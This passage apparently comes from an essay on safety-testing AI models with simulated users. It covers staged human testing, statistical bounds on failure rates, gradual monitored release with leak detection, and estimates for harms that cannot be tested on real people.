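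Outsiders can make similar estimates from public conversations, but with larger errors. OpenAI's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4 when it used WildChat, a public set of conversations, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's short chats. Old public chats would therefore probably be of little help to a shop whose assistant can issue refunds.

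### Testing in stages

Balog and Zhai's advice to narrow the choice by simulation before testing on people also suits safety tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou and colleagues give similar advice and add that the tasks people complete should cover every domain and vary in difficulty. The evaluator should then report whether the ranking of the assistants and the main conclusions stayed the same with people. Agreement among several simulated users is reassuring, but Zhou and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for this check.

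The shop might begin with 20,000 simulated conversations, using several models as the customer and deliberately including rare groups. It would fix the failures it found and drop any version of the assistant that was clearly worse. Next, it could recruit people for four kinds of request, each in an easy and a hard form, with 50 conversations in each of the eight combinations. It should choose scenarios at random within each combination so that it can weight the results by traffic.

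Those 400 human conversations would quickly show a large error in the simulation. If the assistant never failed simulated customers on hard returns but failed 10 of 50 people, the shop would know which part of the simulation to distrust. If it failed none of the 50, its true failure rate on hard returns could still be about 6%. Even with no failures in all 400 conversations, the overall rate could be as high as 0.75%, and the shop would need real traffic to show that it is lower.

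The shop can limit the risk by releasing the assistant gradually. If the leak rate is at most one in a thousand, as the shop believes from the earlier stages, the first 1,000 real conversations should cause no more than about one leak on average. If the true rate is 1%, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing a leak within the first 300 conversations and can then stop the release. After 30,000 real conversations without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate falls to 0.01%, and this bound doesn't depend on simulated customers.

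A monitored release works only if the shop can detect the failure. The shop could run a program that compares every address in an outgoing message with the customer's own, blocks any that don't match, and counts the attempts. This would measure the leak rate without exposing anyone's address, as long as the program worked. No such program can reliably recognise bad medical advice, so a health service would need to contact patients afterwards or have doctors read a random sample of conversations. OpenAI reran its original measurements after release, which also let it judge how far to trust its next forecast.

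### When people can't take part

Some tests would be unacceptable to run with real people, such as tests on suicidal people or tests that let a child talk to an assistant that might behave sexually. In a test of help with biological weapons, a participant who succeeded would have learned something dangerous. Adults can play some of these roles, and clinicians can review the transcripts, but neither method shows how often the assistant would harm actual children or suicidal people.

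Tools can make a test dangerous even with no human user. OpenAI points out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test was meant to predict. To avoid this, it had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded tasks by its employees. It gave that model the original conversation, past tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and read-only access to network services. With these materials, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6%. Schwarzer and Niekum raise the related concern that importance sampling may itself be dangerous when it deliberately provokes many severe failures.

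The shop's gradual release isn't suitable for the worst harms either. The shop might discover a fault when one address leaks, which is a serious but limited harm, but an assistant that could help someone start an epidemic might do so before anyone has seen it fail.

When real people can't take part in a test, an evaluator can still make a cautious estimate. Suppose 0.2% of a chatbot's conversations involve someone in crisis, and the chatbot gives harmful advice to the worst-affected kind of simulated user 5% of the time. Applying that rate to everyone in crisis gives 1,000 harmful conversations in 10 million. The developer could use this figure to decide how many human counsellors to have on call, but shouldn't publish it as an upper limit, because real people in crisis may fare worse than any of the simulated users.
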